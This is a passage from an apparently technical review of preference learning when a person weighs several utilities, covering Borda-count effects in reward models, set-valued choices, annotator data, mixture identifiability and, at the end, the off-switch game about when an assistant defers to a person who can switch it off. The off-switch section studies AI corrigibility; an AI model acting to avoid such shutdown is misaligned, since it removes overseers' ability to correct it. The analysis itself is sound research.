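2. For large s, the Beta distribution is close to a normal distribution with mean t and variance τ² = t(1 − t)/s. (The exact variance has s + 1 in place of s.)
3. So w is about t + τz, where z is a standard normal variable. Substituting this into the first step gives tΔ1 + (1 − t)Δ2 + τz(Δ1 − Δ2).
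4. This is a normal variable with mean tΔ1 + (1 − t)Δ2 and standard deviation τ|Δ1 − Δ2|. She therefore picks x with probability

Φ( (tΔ1 + (1 − t)Δ2) / (τ|Δ1 − Δ2|) ).

This looks like the probit formula for one utility. The numerator is the gap in her weighted utility, and τ|Δ1 − Δ2| replaces √2 σ. Unlike σ, the new noise depends on the pair of options.

Suppose she aims for equal weights, so t = 0.5, and the strength is 20. Then τ = 0.112, and about 95% of her weights lie between 0.29 and 0.71. Laptop b = (3, 3) beats c by two points on speed and loses by one on lightness, so Δ = (2, −1). The weighted gap is 0.5 and the noise is 0.335, so she picks b with probability Φ(1.49), or 93%. Under the exact Beta distribution, she picks b whenever w is above 1/3, which happens 93.5% of the time.

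If the alternative to b is an older laptop that scores (1, 2), then Δ = (2, 1). The weighted gap is 1.5 and the noise is only 0.112, so under the normal approximation she picks b practically 100% of the time. In the exact model she always picks b, because no weight between 0 and 1 could make the older laptop look better. The normal approximation is less reliable when t is near 0 or 1. With t = 0.9, s = 20 and Δ = (0.1, 2), it gives her about a 1% chance of picking the dominated option, though in the exact model she never would.

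Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon regard this person as fully rational, since she never takes a dominated option. It is less clear whether her reversals are mistakes. If she intends to weigh speed and lightness equally, then picking c over b gives her half a point less by her own standard, and a learner that treats this as an error is roughly right. If she has no settled weight, neither choice is an error. The formula is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from her choices alone which is true.

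### What a one-utility learner would conclude

A learner that assumes a single utility and fixed noise converts each choice frequency into a utility gap. The table shows the result with σ = 1 and unlimited data about each pair, keeping t = 0.5 and s = 20.

| Gaps on the two components | Weighted gap | Apparent noise | Picks x | Gap the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.5 | 0.34 | 93% | 2.1 |
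| (20, −10) | 5 | 3.35 | 93% | 2.1 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.11 | 100% | no upper limit |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 100% | no upper limit |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 0.67 | 50% | 0 |

For (2, −1), the learner estimates that she prefers x by about two points and makes a mistake 7% of the time. For (2, 1), the observed choices contain no mistakes, so the learner's estimate keeps growing with more data until the prior limits it. The true weighted gaps in the two cases differ only by a factor of three.

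The second and fourth rows are stranger. Multiplying both gaps by ten doesn't change how often she chooses x, because only the ratio of the gaps determines which weights favor x. With ordinary noise, a person makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, but here she reverses herself just as often. The learner also can't distinguish a trivial improvement on both components from an enormous one. In the last row, the learner concludes that the two options are equally good, although the person may care a great deal about the difference between them.

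Such a learner will also make mistakes when it combines data from several pairs. Laptop e = (4.5, 1.5) dominates a, so she always picks e over a. She picks a over c half the time and e over c 77% of the time. No single utility function can match all three rates, because if a and c were equally good, she would pick e over c every time, as she does with e over a. If the learner sees each pair equally often, its best single-utility fit predicts 91% for e over a, 39% for a over c and 86% for e over c. This fit implies that she mistakenly picks a over e 9% of the time, which she never does, and that she prefers c to a, which she doesn't. An assistant that attributes these errors to her will have less reason to leave decisions to her, as a later section explains.

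The linear weights are not essential. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon cite other models in which a person first narrows the options to the undominated ones, then chooses among them by a second, partly random criterion. If she tosses a coin whenever two options are incomparable, every such pair looks like a tie.

### Set-valued and forced answers in experiments

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga compared forced choices with set-valued ones in a simulation adapted from Chau and colleagues. Each option has one of two hidden states, and each of the three possible combinations of states has its own random utility function. In the forced version, the two options' states determine which function decides the winner. The winners can form cycles because different pairs use different functions. In the set-valued version, the simulated person rejects an option only if the other is better on all three functions,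 and otherwise keeps both.

The model for set-valued choices predicted held-out answers more accurately than three methods for forced choices. One assumes a single utility function, while the other two can also represent cyclic preferences. When the simulation had only one utility, the set-valued model was the same as the one-utility model, and both were more accurate than the other two.

Their second comparison also involved no human subjects, because it used the five datasets of physical measurements from the previous section. They forced a choice in each conflict either by majority, picking the option that was better on two of the three outputs, or by tossing a coin. The table gives the average accuracy over five random splits, with the range across the three forced-choice methods.

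| Dataset | Set-valued answers | Forced, by majority | Forced, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.90 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.73–0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.80 |

The set-valued model has the highest accuracy on every dataset except Slump, where the one-utility method reaches 0.93 with majority answers. Perhaps the majority answers there fit a single utility well, but majority answers don't always do so. If three options score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3), the first beats the second on two outputs, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two, so no single utility can fit all three choices. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga also ran a Bayesian test on the majority results, treating differences below one percentage point as equivalent. The test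 clearly favored the set-valued model over each of the others.

However, the columns report scores on different tasks. The set-valued model has to predict one of three answers and gets credit for predicting "both". The forced-choice methods presumably had to predict forced answers, which in the random version are decided by a coin toss when the utilities conflict. If 52% of the AM pairs involve a conflict, a learner that knew every utility exactly would still score only 74% on that version. Some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.74 may therefore come from unpredictable test answers rather than worse learning.

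EDM and Jura have identical random results for each of the three methods, and for EDM two of the three are higher than the corresponding majority results. Coin tosses should not be easier to predict than a fixed rule, so this could be a copying error.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga conclude that it is better to let a person report incomparability when her inconsistencies come from conflicting utilities. The majority results support this for people who follow the Pareto rule exactly, as the simulated ones do, but they don't show how real people would use the option to report incomparability.

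### Hidden standards and the Borda count

Preference data for language models usually combine many people's answers, but the same problem arises when one person applies several standards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what the reward model learns when the answers depend on hidden context, meaning factors missing from the model's input. These could be who is answering, which standard they are applying, or a random error in their judgment.

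They prove that the learned utility ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to an option's average probability of winning against the other options. The result assumes the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score. Apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, fitting the model adjusts the scores until each option's predicted win rate matches its observed one. Since an option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the options in the same order as the observed win rates.

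Suppose the laptop buyer judges 60% of comparisons by speed alone and 40% by lightness alone, and the data do not record which.

| Laptop | Place on speed | Place on lightness | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | first | last | 0.60 |
| b | second | second | 0.67 |
| c | last | first | 0.40 |
| d | third | third | 0.33 |

The learned utility ranks b first, even though a beats b 60% of the time. This happens because d always loses to b but beats a 40% of the time. Without d in the data, b's win rate falls to 0.50 while a's stays at 0.60, so a ranks first. The order of a and b therefore depends on whether the data include d, a laptop the buyer would never choose if b were available.

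Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals the average of an option's percentile under each hidden context. For the buyer, the learned utility therefore depends only on where a laptop ranks on each standard, not on how far ahead it is. If laptop a became ten times as fast, its learned utility would not change. The researchers illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The learned utility ranks information about the grant too low, because a large benefit to one student counts no more than a slight annoyance to another.

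The Borda count ranks options by expected utility if the hidden context adds errors that are independent and identically distributed across options, with a distribution that is not too unusual in shape. Randomly varying weights do not meet this condition, because the same weights w affect both options and have a larger effect on options with very uneven scores.

This can change the ranking even when the majority choice in every pair agrees with the weighted utilities. Suppose three laptops have scores (4, 1.1), (2.5, 2.5) and (2.3, 2.3), and a buyer has t = 0.5 and s = 20. The laptops' weighted utilities are 2.55, 2.5 and 2.3. She picks the first over the second 56% of the time and over the third 78% of the time, and always picks the second over the third. The average win rate is 67% for the first laptop and 72% for the second, so the learner ranks the second higher.

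Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that cases like this are possible. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. So part of the problem comes from the answers, not from the Bradley–Terry model.

One experiment tested this effect on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Reward models trained on these data then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a language model to produce harmful content. The model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of these prompts, the one trained only on the helpfulness data for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model judged helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy,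 nearly as high as the helpfulness model's 72.6%. Combining the two standards into a single score therefore kept most of the information about helpfulness but lost much of the information about harmlessness.

The conflict did leave a trace in the forced choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a model that gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single number. The share of the variation that the responses themselves could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. This is a sign that something is missing from the data, though it does not reveal what the missing standards are. (The next section covers methods that try to recover them.)

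### What annotators can answer in 2025 and 2026

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon write that preference data for aligning AI systems generally come from forced choices, and call the current procedure "flawed from the start". *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a well-known example, ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks her to click the one she prefers.

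Other recent projects do let annotators decline to pick a winner, though mostly when they evaluate models or check the quality of existing labels. *TaP* (2025) lets annotators choose either response or a tie when they check preferences that language models generated. The evaluation guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) also include a tie. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a fourth option, "Both bad / cannot judge".

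None of these answers quite means that the options are incomparable. A tie in *Learning When to Trust* means that both responses are equally good by the stated criterion, and the fourth answer is for responses that are wrong, malformed or impossible to judge reliably. An annotator who finds one response more accurate and the other kinder has to call them equal or pick one. A learner that takes her answer literally will make the mistake described in the first section, treating someone who is torn as indifferent.

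Researchers may also discard the answers that would reveal a conflict. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they favored the same response in 68% of cases. Consistency was low when they had first rated one response only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on comparisons in which one response was "much better". This makes for a cleaner test, but it removes the pairs on which people are most likely to be torn. We can't tell from the repeated judgments whether these participants' weights changed or they just saw little difference between the responses.

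*PrivacyAlign* (2026) comes closest to collecting separate utilities. Its annotators compare two actions an AI agent could take. They mark whether each action leaks sensitive information and whether it leaves out information the task needs, then say which action they prefer overall. This records any conflict between the two standards and how the annotator resolved it. But the standards are fixed in advance and have only two levels each, and the researchers review and then drop answers marked "unsure".

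These projects are not a representative sample, and most are research studies rather than pipelines for commercial models. But they suggest that the complaint about forced choices is partly out of date, since annotators can often decline to pick a winner, though they can rarely give their reason.

### The case for forced choices

Forced choices have a real advantage, which is that they reveal how a person trades her utilities off against each other. If the laptop buyer follows the Pareto rule and can keep both, she keeps both of {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, and the learner finds out nothing about how much lightness she would give up for speed. If she has to pick one, she takes b over c when her weight on speed is above 1/3, a over c when it is above 1/2 and a over b when it is above 2/3. With t = 0.5 and s = 20, she picks the first laptop in these comparisons about 93%, 50% and 7% of the time.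 A learner that knew the scores could conclude that her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3 about 87% of the time. (Like the sums in the second section, these weights depend on the scales of the scores.)

This matters because she will usually buy only one laptop. An assistant that has learned only which laptops dominate others cannot choose between a and c for her, no matter how accurate its estimates are.

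Forced choices may also give more information per answer when there are many utilities. With five independent utilities, an answer about a random pair of options carries only 0.40 bits if the person may keep both. A forced answer can carry up to one bit, but that information is about the weighted combination of the utilities rather than each utility separately.

People may also choose "both" to avoid effort. Deciding between two long responses is tiring, and an annotator who is paid by the task has a reason to call them equal and move on. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs of conversations as equally good. We can't tell from that number alone how many pairs were really equal, how many had different strengths, and how many the annotators didn't look at closely. A learner that treated every such answer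 as evidence that the person's utilities conflict would overestimate how often they do. Response times in Gerasimou's gift-card experiment gave no sign that people ticked both bundles to save effort, but those people had a real payment at stake, whereas an annotator usually risks nothing by calling two responses equal.

One could first ask her whether she would be content with either option, and then which she would take if she had to pick one. The first answer is evidence about the components and the second is evidence about the weights, as long as the learner does not treat the second as a sign of dominance. This would take more of her time, and she could still answer the first question carelessly, but she could no longer avoid comparing the options by quickly answering "both".

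## Which other data and methods separate the utilities?

A forced choice between two laptops combines everything the buyer cares about into one answer. Researchers have tried to recover the separate utilities by asking about one criterion at a time, recording who gave each answer, offering three options instead of two, or looking for structure in the options' features. Most of this work concerns a population in which each person has one utility function and people differ, whereas the laptop buyer has several utility functions herself. The two problems share much of their mathematics, and the literature often treats them as one, but they need different data.

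### Many people or one divided person

Here are three groups of buyers that a shop might have.

- Specialists: half of them care only about speed and half only about lightness.
- Switchers: each of them cares about both, and when she has to pick one laptop she judges by speed or by lightness at random.
- Settled buyers: each of them cares about both but has fixed weights for resolving conflicts. Half put a weight of 0.9 on speed and half put 0.1.

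If nobody records who gave which answer, forced choices among laptops a, b, c and d look the same in all three groups. Putting a weight of 0.9 on speed gives the same ranking of the four laptops as speed alone, and a weight of 0.1 gives the same ranking as lightness alone. The table shows what other data would reveal, assuming the Pareto rule and no errors.

| Observation | Specialists | Switchers | Settled buyers |
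|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a over c, all answers pooled | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same buyer gives the same answer twice | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Keeps both a and c when allowed to | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Repeating a question identifies the switchers, and letting buyers keep both laptops identifies the specialists. Real data would be less clear, because a switcher who changes her mind only from day to day would look consistent if the shop asked her twice in a minute, and a specialist who makes mistakes would look a little like a switcher.

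Benavoli and Azzimonti mention that several utilities can be interpreted as belonging to distinct subjects, or "multi-self". This interpretation fits a committee that rejects an option only when all its members prefer the same alternative, because that is the Pareto rule with one utility per member. It does not fit specialists who answer a survey one by one, since each names a winner.

The difference matters to an assistant because it can choose between a and c for a specialist once it knows which kind she is, but there is no such fact to learn about a switcher.

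### Asking about one criterion at a time

The most direct way to separate the utilities is to ask about each one. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, study comparisons such as which of two self-driving cars is more predictable. Their data are win rates, one for each pair of options on each criterion. Because every question names its criterion, the learner knows the labels. If a buyer says that laptop a is faster than b and b is faster than c, the learner also knows that b is the compromise among the three.

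Bhatia and colleagues prove that, for n options and d criteria, their method's error falls below ε after on the order of n²d/ε² random comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no method can do much better in general. The number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to the number of criteria. The n² arises because the method estimates every pair separately, with no smoothness assumption. When a person with five independent utilities could keep both options, the learner needed at least 12.5 times as many answers as with one utility. An answer about a named criterion can carry a full bit however many criteria there are, so five criteria need only five times as many answers.

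The learner still has to combine the criteria. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two driving policies, one comfortable (A) and one fast (B). In their example, 60% of people prefer A to B overall, but a majority prefers an even mixture of the two (R) to either one, because R is acceptable on both comfort and speed. If overall win rates averaged, R would beat A with probability only ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 = 45%. They therefore assume that win rates average within each criterion, but not overall.

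Their solution asks the designer for a target set S of acceptable win rates, such as at least 40% on both comfort and speed. The Blackwell winner is the lottery π over options that solves

minimise over π the maximum over π′ of distance( P(π, π′), S ),

where P(π, π′) lists the win rates of π against a rival lottery π′, with one entry per criterion. It is the lottery that stays closest to the target against its worst rival. With one criterion and a target of 50%, it reduces to a von Neumann winner, which beats or ties every rival. A suitable target set can reproduce any weighted sum of criteria, but some Blackwell winners do not correspond to any weighted sum.

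The Blackwell winner can be an odd choice for laptops. Suppose there are no errors, the target is a 40% win rate on both criteria, and distance is the largest shortfall on either. Against a, a lottery gets credit on speed only when it also draws a, which counts as half a win. Against c, it gets credit on lightness only when it also draws c, which again counts as half a win. The best lottery is therefore a coin flip between a and c, and its lowest win rate is 25%. The compromise b gets no probability because it always loses to a on speed and to c on lightness, and the method ignores the size of those losses. A car can blend two driving styles by alternating between them, but a buyer who flips a coin between a and c still ends up with an extreme laptop.

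Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea on people. In the first phase, 50 subjects compared five driving policies overall and on five criteria (less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative, less risk of collision). Policy C won overall and under all nine weightings of the criteria that the researchers tried. From two target sets fixed before the data came in, they derived two randomized policies, which drew a new driving style every 18 time steps. In the second phase, 41 subjects compared these with the original policies. One randomized policy was preferred to C by 66% of subjects, but 71% preferred C to the other.

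The researchers report a p-value of 0.03 for the success. But they hypothesized that at least one of the two policies would beat C, and a simple correction for having two chances doubles the p-value to 0.06. The failure is at least as informative, because it shows how much the result depends on the target set, which the designer has to choose. The study pooled its subjects, so it estimated a population's win rates on each criterion rather than any one person's utilities.

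One could ask a single buyer the same questions. The main limitation would be that she can answer only about criteria someone has thought to name. Her answers on different criteria may also overlap, as they probably do for "less aggressive" and "more conservative".

### Recording who answered

If the criteria are unknown, it helps to know which answers came from the same person. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, use this to train reward models for many users at once. They observe ordinary forced choices with a user's identity attached. In one version of their model, user i's reward for an option x is

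w₁ᵢ r₁(x) + … + w_Kᵢ r_K(x),

where all users share the K prototype rewards r₁, …, r_K, and each user has her own non-negative weights that add up to one. A new user needs only a few answers because the learner has only her weights to estimate.

The model gives each user a single reward for each option, so it cannot represent a user's inner conflict, even though its prototypes look like a utility vector. It can describe specialists or settled buyers, but it would treat a switcher's reversals as noise.

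Chen and colleagues tested PAL on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A rule based on the summaries' length generated the answers, with a majority of users preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of held-out answers from users in the training data and 91.6% from new users, after ten answers from each new user. An earlier personalized method reached about 91% and 55%, respectively. The result shows that PAL can find two opposed types when the data are built to contain them. PAL was also about 2% more accurate than the best earlier model at predicting people's choices between generated images, but that alone does not show the improvement came from modeling individual differences.

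Even two answers per person help separate the utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person belongs to a type with its own reward function. It proves that one cannot learn from anonymous comparisons how options rank by average reward across types, which generalizes the hidden-context result in the previous section. But answers linked to the same person show how much people differ. Let p be the overall probability of picking x over y, and J the probability that a person asked twice would pick x both times. Then J − p² is the variance between people in the probability of picking x. For laptops a and c, this variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 among specialists and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 among switchers. In practice nobody has to answer the same question twice, because Shirali and colleagues estimate J with a model trained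 on linked answers to different questions.

Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average gap gives an estimate of the variance of the reward gaps. Suppose half the people prefer x by one point and half prefer y by one point, with Bradley–Terry errors. Then p = 0.5, J = 0.303 and the slope is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.053/0.0625 = 0.85. This is below the true variance of 1 because the calculation approximates the logistic function by a straight line.

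Richer data allow an exact result. Suppose one person of each type answers every question. With two types and reward gaps Δ₁ and Δ₂, the Bradley–Terry model implies

P(both pick x) / P(both pick y) = exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂).

The unanimous answers alone therefore determine the average gap. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. They prove that with more than three types, any training objective of this kind that converges to the right answer must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In an experiment with three simulated types that favored long, short and medium texts, using only unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a separate reward model's agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%.

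The same algebra applies to one person with several utilities if her errors are logistic and independent across components. She keeps x alone when it looks better on every component, which is like a unanimous vote. In the earlier example with three components, she kept x alone 9% of the time and y alone 4% of the time. With logistic errors, the sum of the three gaps would be identifiable and equal to ln(9/4), or about 0.81.

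### Offering three options instead of two

If each person answers only one question, no two answers can be linked to the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that pairwise choices then do not identify the distribution of preferences in the population. In their counterexample, half the people have some linear reward function and the other half have its negative. Choices between any two options split 50–50, whatever the reward function is.

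The problem is not limited to even splits. Suppose 60% of people have a reward function r and 40% have −r. If L is the logistic function and Δ is the gap between two options under r, the share picking the first option is

0.6 L(Δ) + 0.4 L(−Δ) = 0.4 + 0.2 L(Δ).

The share would be the same if 20% of the population had r and 80% were indifferent to everything, because indifferent people pick each option half the time. So pairwise data can't distinguish a population in sharp conflict from a mostly indifferent one with a mild overall preference.

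Adding a third option separates such cases. Suppose r gives three options rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and half the people have r while the other half have −r. Under the logistic model, the two groups together pick the middle option about 12% of the time and each of the others about 44% of the time. Indifferent people would pick each option a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem by Fox and others (2012) that choices from three or more options identify the whole distribution of linear rewards. The theorem requires that the options' features vary enough in every direction, that the distribution not have very heavy tails, and that the options a person sees not depend on her preferences.

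Standard binary comparisons can separate the utilities if there are only two types, but not if preferences could have any distribution, however much data there is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that anonymous pairwise choices among at least five options almost always identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types, including their shares. For n options, there are 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 choice frequencies, so four options give six frequencies for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine. To prove that the solution is unique apart from which type is labelled first, they used algebra software to check one case with five options and a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend the result to almost all others.

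"Almost all" excludes a set of cases with zero volume, such as types with exactly opposite rewards. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, calls this generic identifiability; strict identifiability allows no exceptions. The two results are therefore compatible. Learning the utilities in a population close to an exception would still take a lot of data, because its choice frequencies would be close to those of a quite different population.

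Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a method, EM-DPO, that sorts annotators into K types and trains a language model for each. It starts with K copies of one model and repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability that she belongs to each type, given her answers and the current models.
2. Retrain each model on all the answers, weighting each answer by the probability that its annotator belongs to that type, and update the types' shares.

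Suppose there are two equally common types, and an annotator's three answers have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under the first type and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 under the second. The products are 0.336 and 0.12, so she belongs to the first type with probability 0.336/0.456 = 74%.

The test of the method used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per simulated person. The table shows how accurately the best of the trained models predicted each personality's choices.

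| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices help with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy is still far below what is possible when the types are known. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in a choice among three options rather than two. For the third personality, three-way choices do slightly worse than pairs.

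These identification results also apply to one person who switches between standards, since her successive answers are like single answers from different people. They do not apply to someone who keeps every undominated option. If she makes no errors, her choices from larger sets of options add no information beyond her choices from pairs, as the second section explained.

### Looking for directions inside a reward model

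Other methods keep ordinary pairwise data and look for structure in the responses. A language model represents a response as an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. A linear reward is a direction in the space of embeddings. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) takes the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in each comparison. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a separate reward. The method needs no criteria or annotator identities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, reports that the first direction follows the majority preference and the others correspond to different attributes.

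These directions are probably not people's separate utilities. Swapping the winner and loser of a comparison reverses the difference between their embeddings, but doesn't change its size along any direction. People's choices therefore affect the result only through the average difference, which standard principal component analysis subtracts. If the responses in a dataset differ mainly in length, length will be one of the first directions even if nobody cares about it. The directions are also perpendicular, which utilities need not be. The choices become important in a later step, which combines the directions to fit a particular person's preferences.

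Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) also use annotator identities in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their model gives each person a reward direction that is the sum of a shared direction and a personal deviation, both built from a small set of basis directions. They point out that the individual basis directions are not identifiable. Suppose one buyer's reward is 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × lightness and another's is 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × lightness. A model with speed and lightness as its basis fits both buyers, but so does one that uses the two buyers' rewards as its basis. One person's judgments of dominance, by contrast, can identify separate linear components, as the second section explained.

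On simulated users with planted differences, a user's own direction predicted held-out choices 40 percentage points better than another user's did. On two datasets of real people's preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero. For 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shared direction alone was about three percentage points more accurate than the reward model that Eldagla and colleagues started from.

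The method can find strong differences in such data. When the researchers planted two groups with opposite tastes in PRISM's embeddings, personal directions reached 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for a single shared one. They acknowledge that real differences could be weaker or take a form the embeddings do not capture. Each person's weights may also vary from one answer to the next, as the first table suggests, in which case the conflict is within people and a personal direction will not capture it. So the null result does not show that people agree with each other or that each person's choices are consistent.

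Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug that shows how easily these methods can appear to succeed. The released code for LoRe, an earlier personalized method, stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred response by its punctuation. After the researchers fixed the bug, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

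Naming a direction is also difficult. The researchers asked two language models to write contrasting examples of six concepts, then calculated a direction for each concept from each model's examples. The two directions for formatting nearly matched, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, but the two for repetition were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.25.

### Choosing the next question

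The learner can often gain more by choosing its questions than by collecting more random answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti mention this as one use of the uncertainty that a Gaussian process provides. A standard approach is to ask the question with the largest expected information gain,

H(answer) − average over u of H(answer | u),

where H measures uncertainty in bits and the average is over the learner's posterior for the utility vector u. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the part of this uncertainty that would remain even if it knew her utilities.

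The second term matters a great deal when a person has several utilities. If a switcher has to pick a or c, she is equally likely to pick either, so the first term is one bit. But her answer would be just as random if the learner knew her utilities exactly, so the second term is also one bit and the gain is zero. A learner that asked the questions whose answers it could least predict would keep returning to the pairs on which she is torn.

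The best question also depends on the rule she follows. Suppose the learner knows all her pairwise choices among a, b, c and d, but not which of a, b and c is the compromise or which ranking is for speed. It considers the six possibilities equally likely and expects no errors. The table shows how many bits it would gain from each of four questions.

| Question | Pareto rule | Best-on-some-component rule |
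|---|---|---|
| Which of a and b would you keep? | 0 | 0 |
| Which of a, b and c would you keep? | 0 | 1.58 |
| Is a faster than b? | 1 | 1 |
| Would you keep b, or a coin flip between a and c, or both? | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last row assumes that the compromise laptop, whichever it is, scores higher on both components than a coin flip between the other two. Under the Pareto rule, asking about speed is the best of the four, and at most three such questions settle both rankings. If the learner does not know that speed matters to her, the lottery is the only one of the four that helps.

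The learner can also choose questions to find out which of its two problems it faces. Suppose it considers specialists and switchers equally likely. If it asks one buyer twice to choose between a and c, it gains only 0.31 bits of information, because a switcher gives the same answer half the time. If it asks her once and gives her the option to keep both, it gains 1 bit. If the two equally likely possibilities are instead specialists and settled buyers, it gains nothing by repeating the question, but still gains 1 bit by offering the option to keep both.

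Choosing questions actively can violate an assumption behind the identification results for anonymous data. The theorem by Fox and others assumes that the options a person sees do not depend on her preferences. A learner that chooses each question based on her earlier answers violates this assumption, so anyone who later pools the answers without recording who gave them could draw the wrong conclusions about the population. Bhatia and colleagues leave open how to actively choose questions about separate criteria.

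## When does uncertainty about one utility make an assistant defer?

An assistant that has learned from a person's choices must decide when to act on its estimate and when to ask her. Suppose that she has a single utility function. In the refund example, the assistant can order an inspection (x), leave the immediate refund (o) in place, or defer to the employee. Asking her is useful if she knows her preferences better than the assistant does, but she may make a mistake that the assistant would have avoided.

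### From an off switch to a signalling game

The model began with *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has three moves. It can carry out an action worth U to a person, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. The robot tries to maximise her utility but has only a probability distribution for U.

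"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if a person always chooses the better outcome, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U, the action's utility to her, could be either positive or negative, because she will stop the action exactly when it would harm her. If the robot is certain of U, however, waiting is optimal only if she never makes mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing that, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

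Her decision is valuable because it depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and switching off, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of irrationality. They found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that this version models an irrational person as minimising her own utility. That is less strange than it sounds, because a person who picks the better of two options 76% of the time behaves like someone who maximises her utility with probability 0.76 and minimises it otherwise. Their more serious objection is that the robot never learns from her choices.

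They therefore recast the problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to another player, who then acts. It has four steps:

1. Chance draws the person's utility function from a Gaussian process prior, and also draws her errors.
2. She sends a message, which is a dataset of her choices.
3. The assistant computes its posterior and then acts, does nothing or defers.
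4. If it defers, she chooses between x and o, and may make an error.

A standard signalling game does not include the last step. Both players know the prior and the choice noise σ, and the assistant's payoff is the person's utility.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that she has no reason to lie in her message, because the assistant's goal is to satisfy her preferences and a false message could lead it to the worse option. This shows that lying can hurt her, but not that honesty is always best. Suppose she prefers a home at 20 degrees to one at 25 but, unusually, prefers 24 degrees to 21. If she reports only the first preference, the assistant will expect her to prefer 21 to 24. If it then chooses 21, she would have done better to lie. This risk should shrink as she reports more of her choices.

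### What each move is worth

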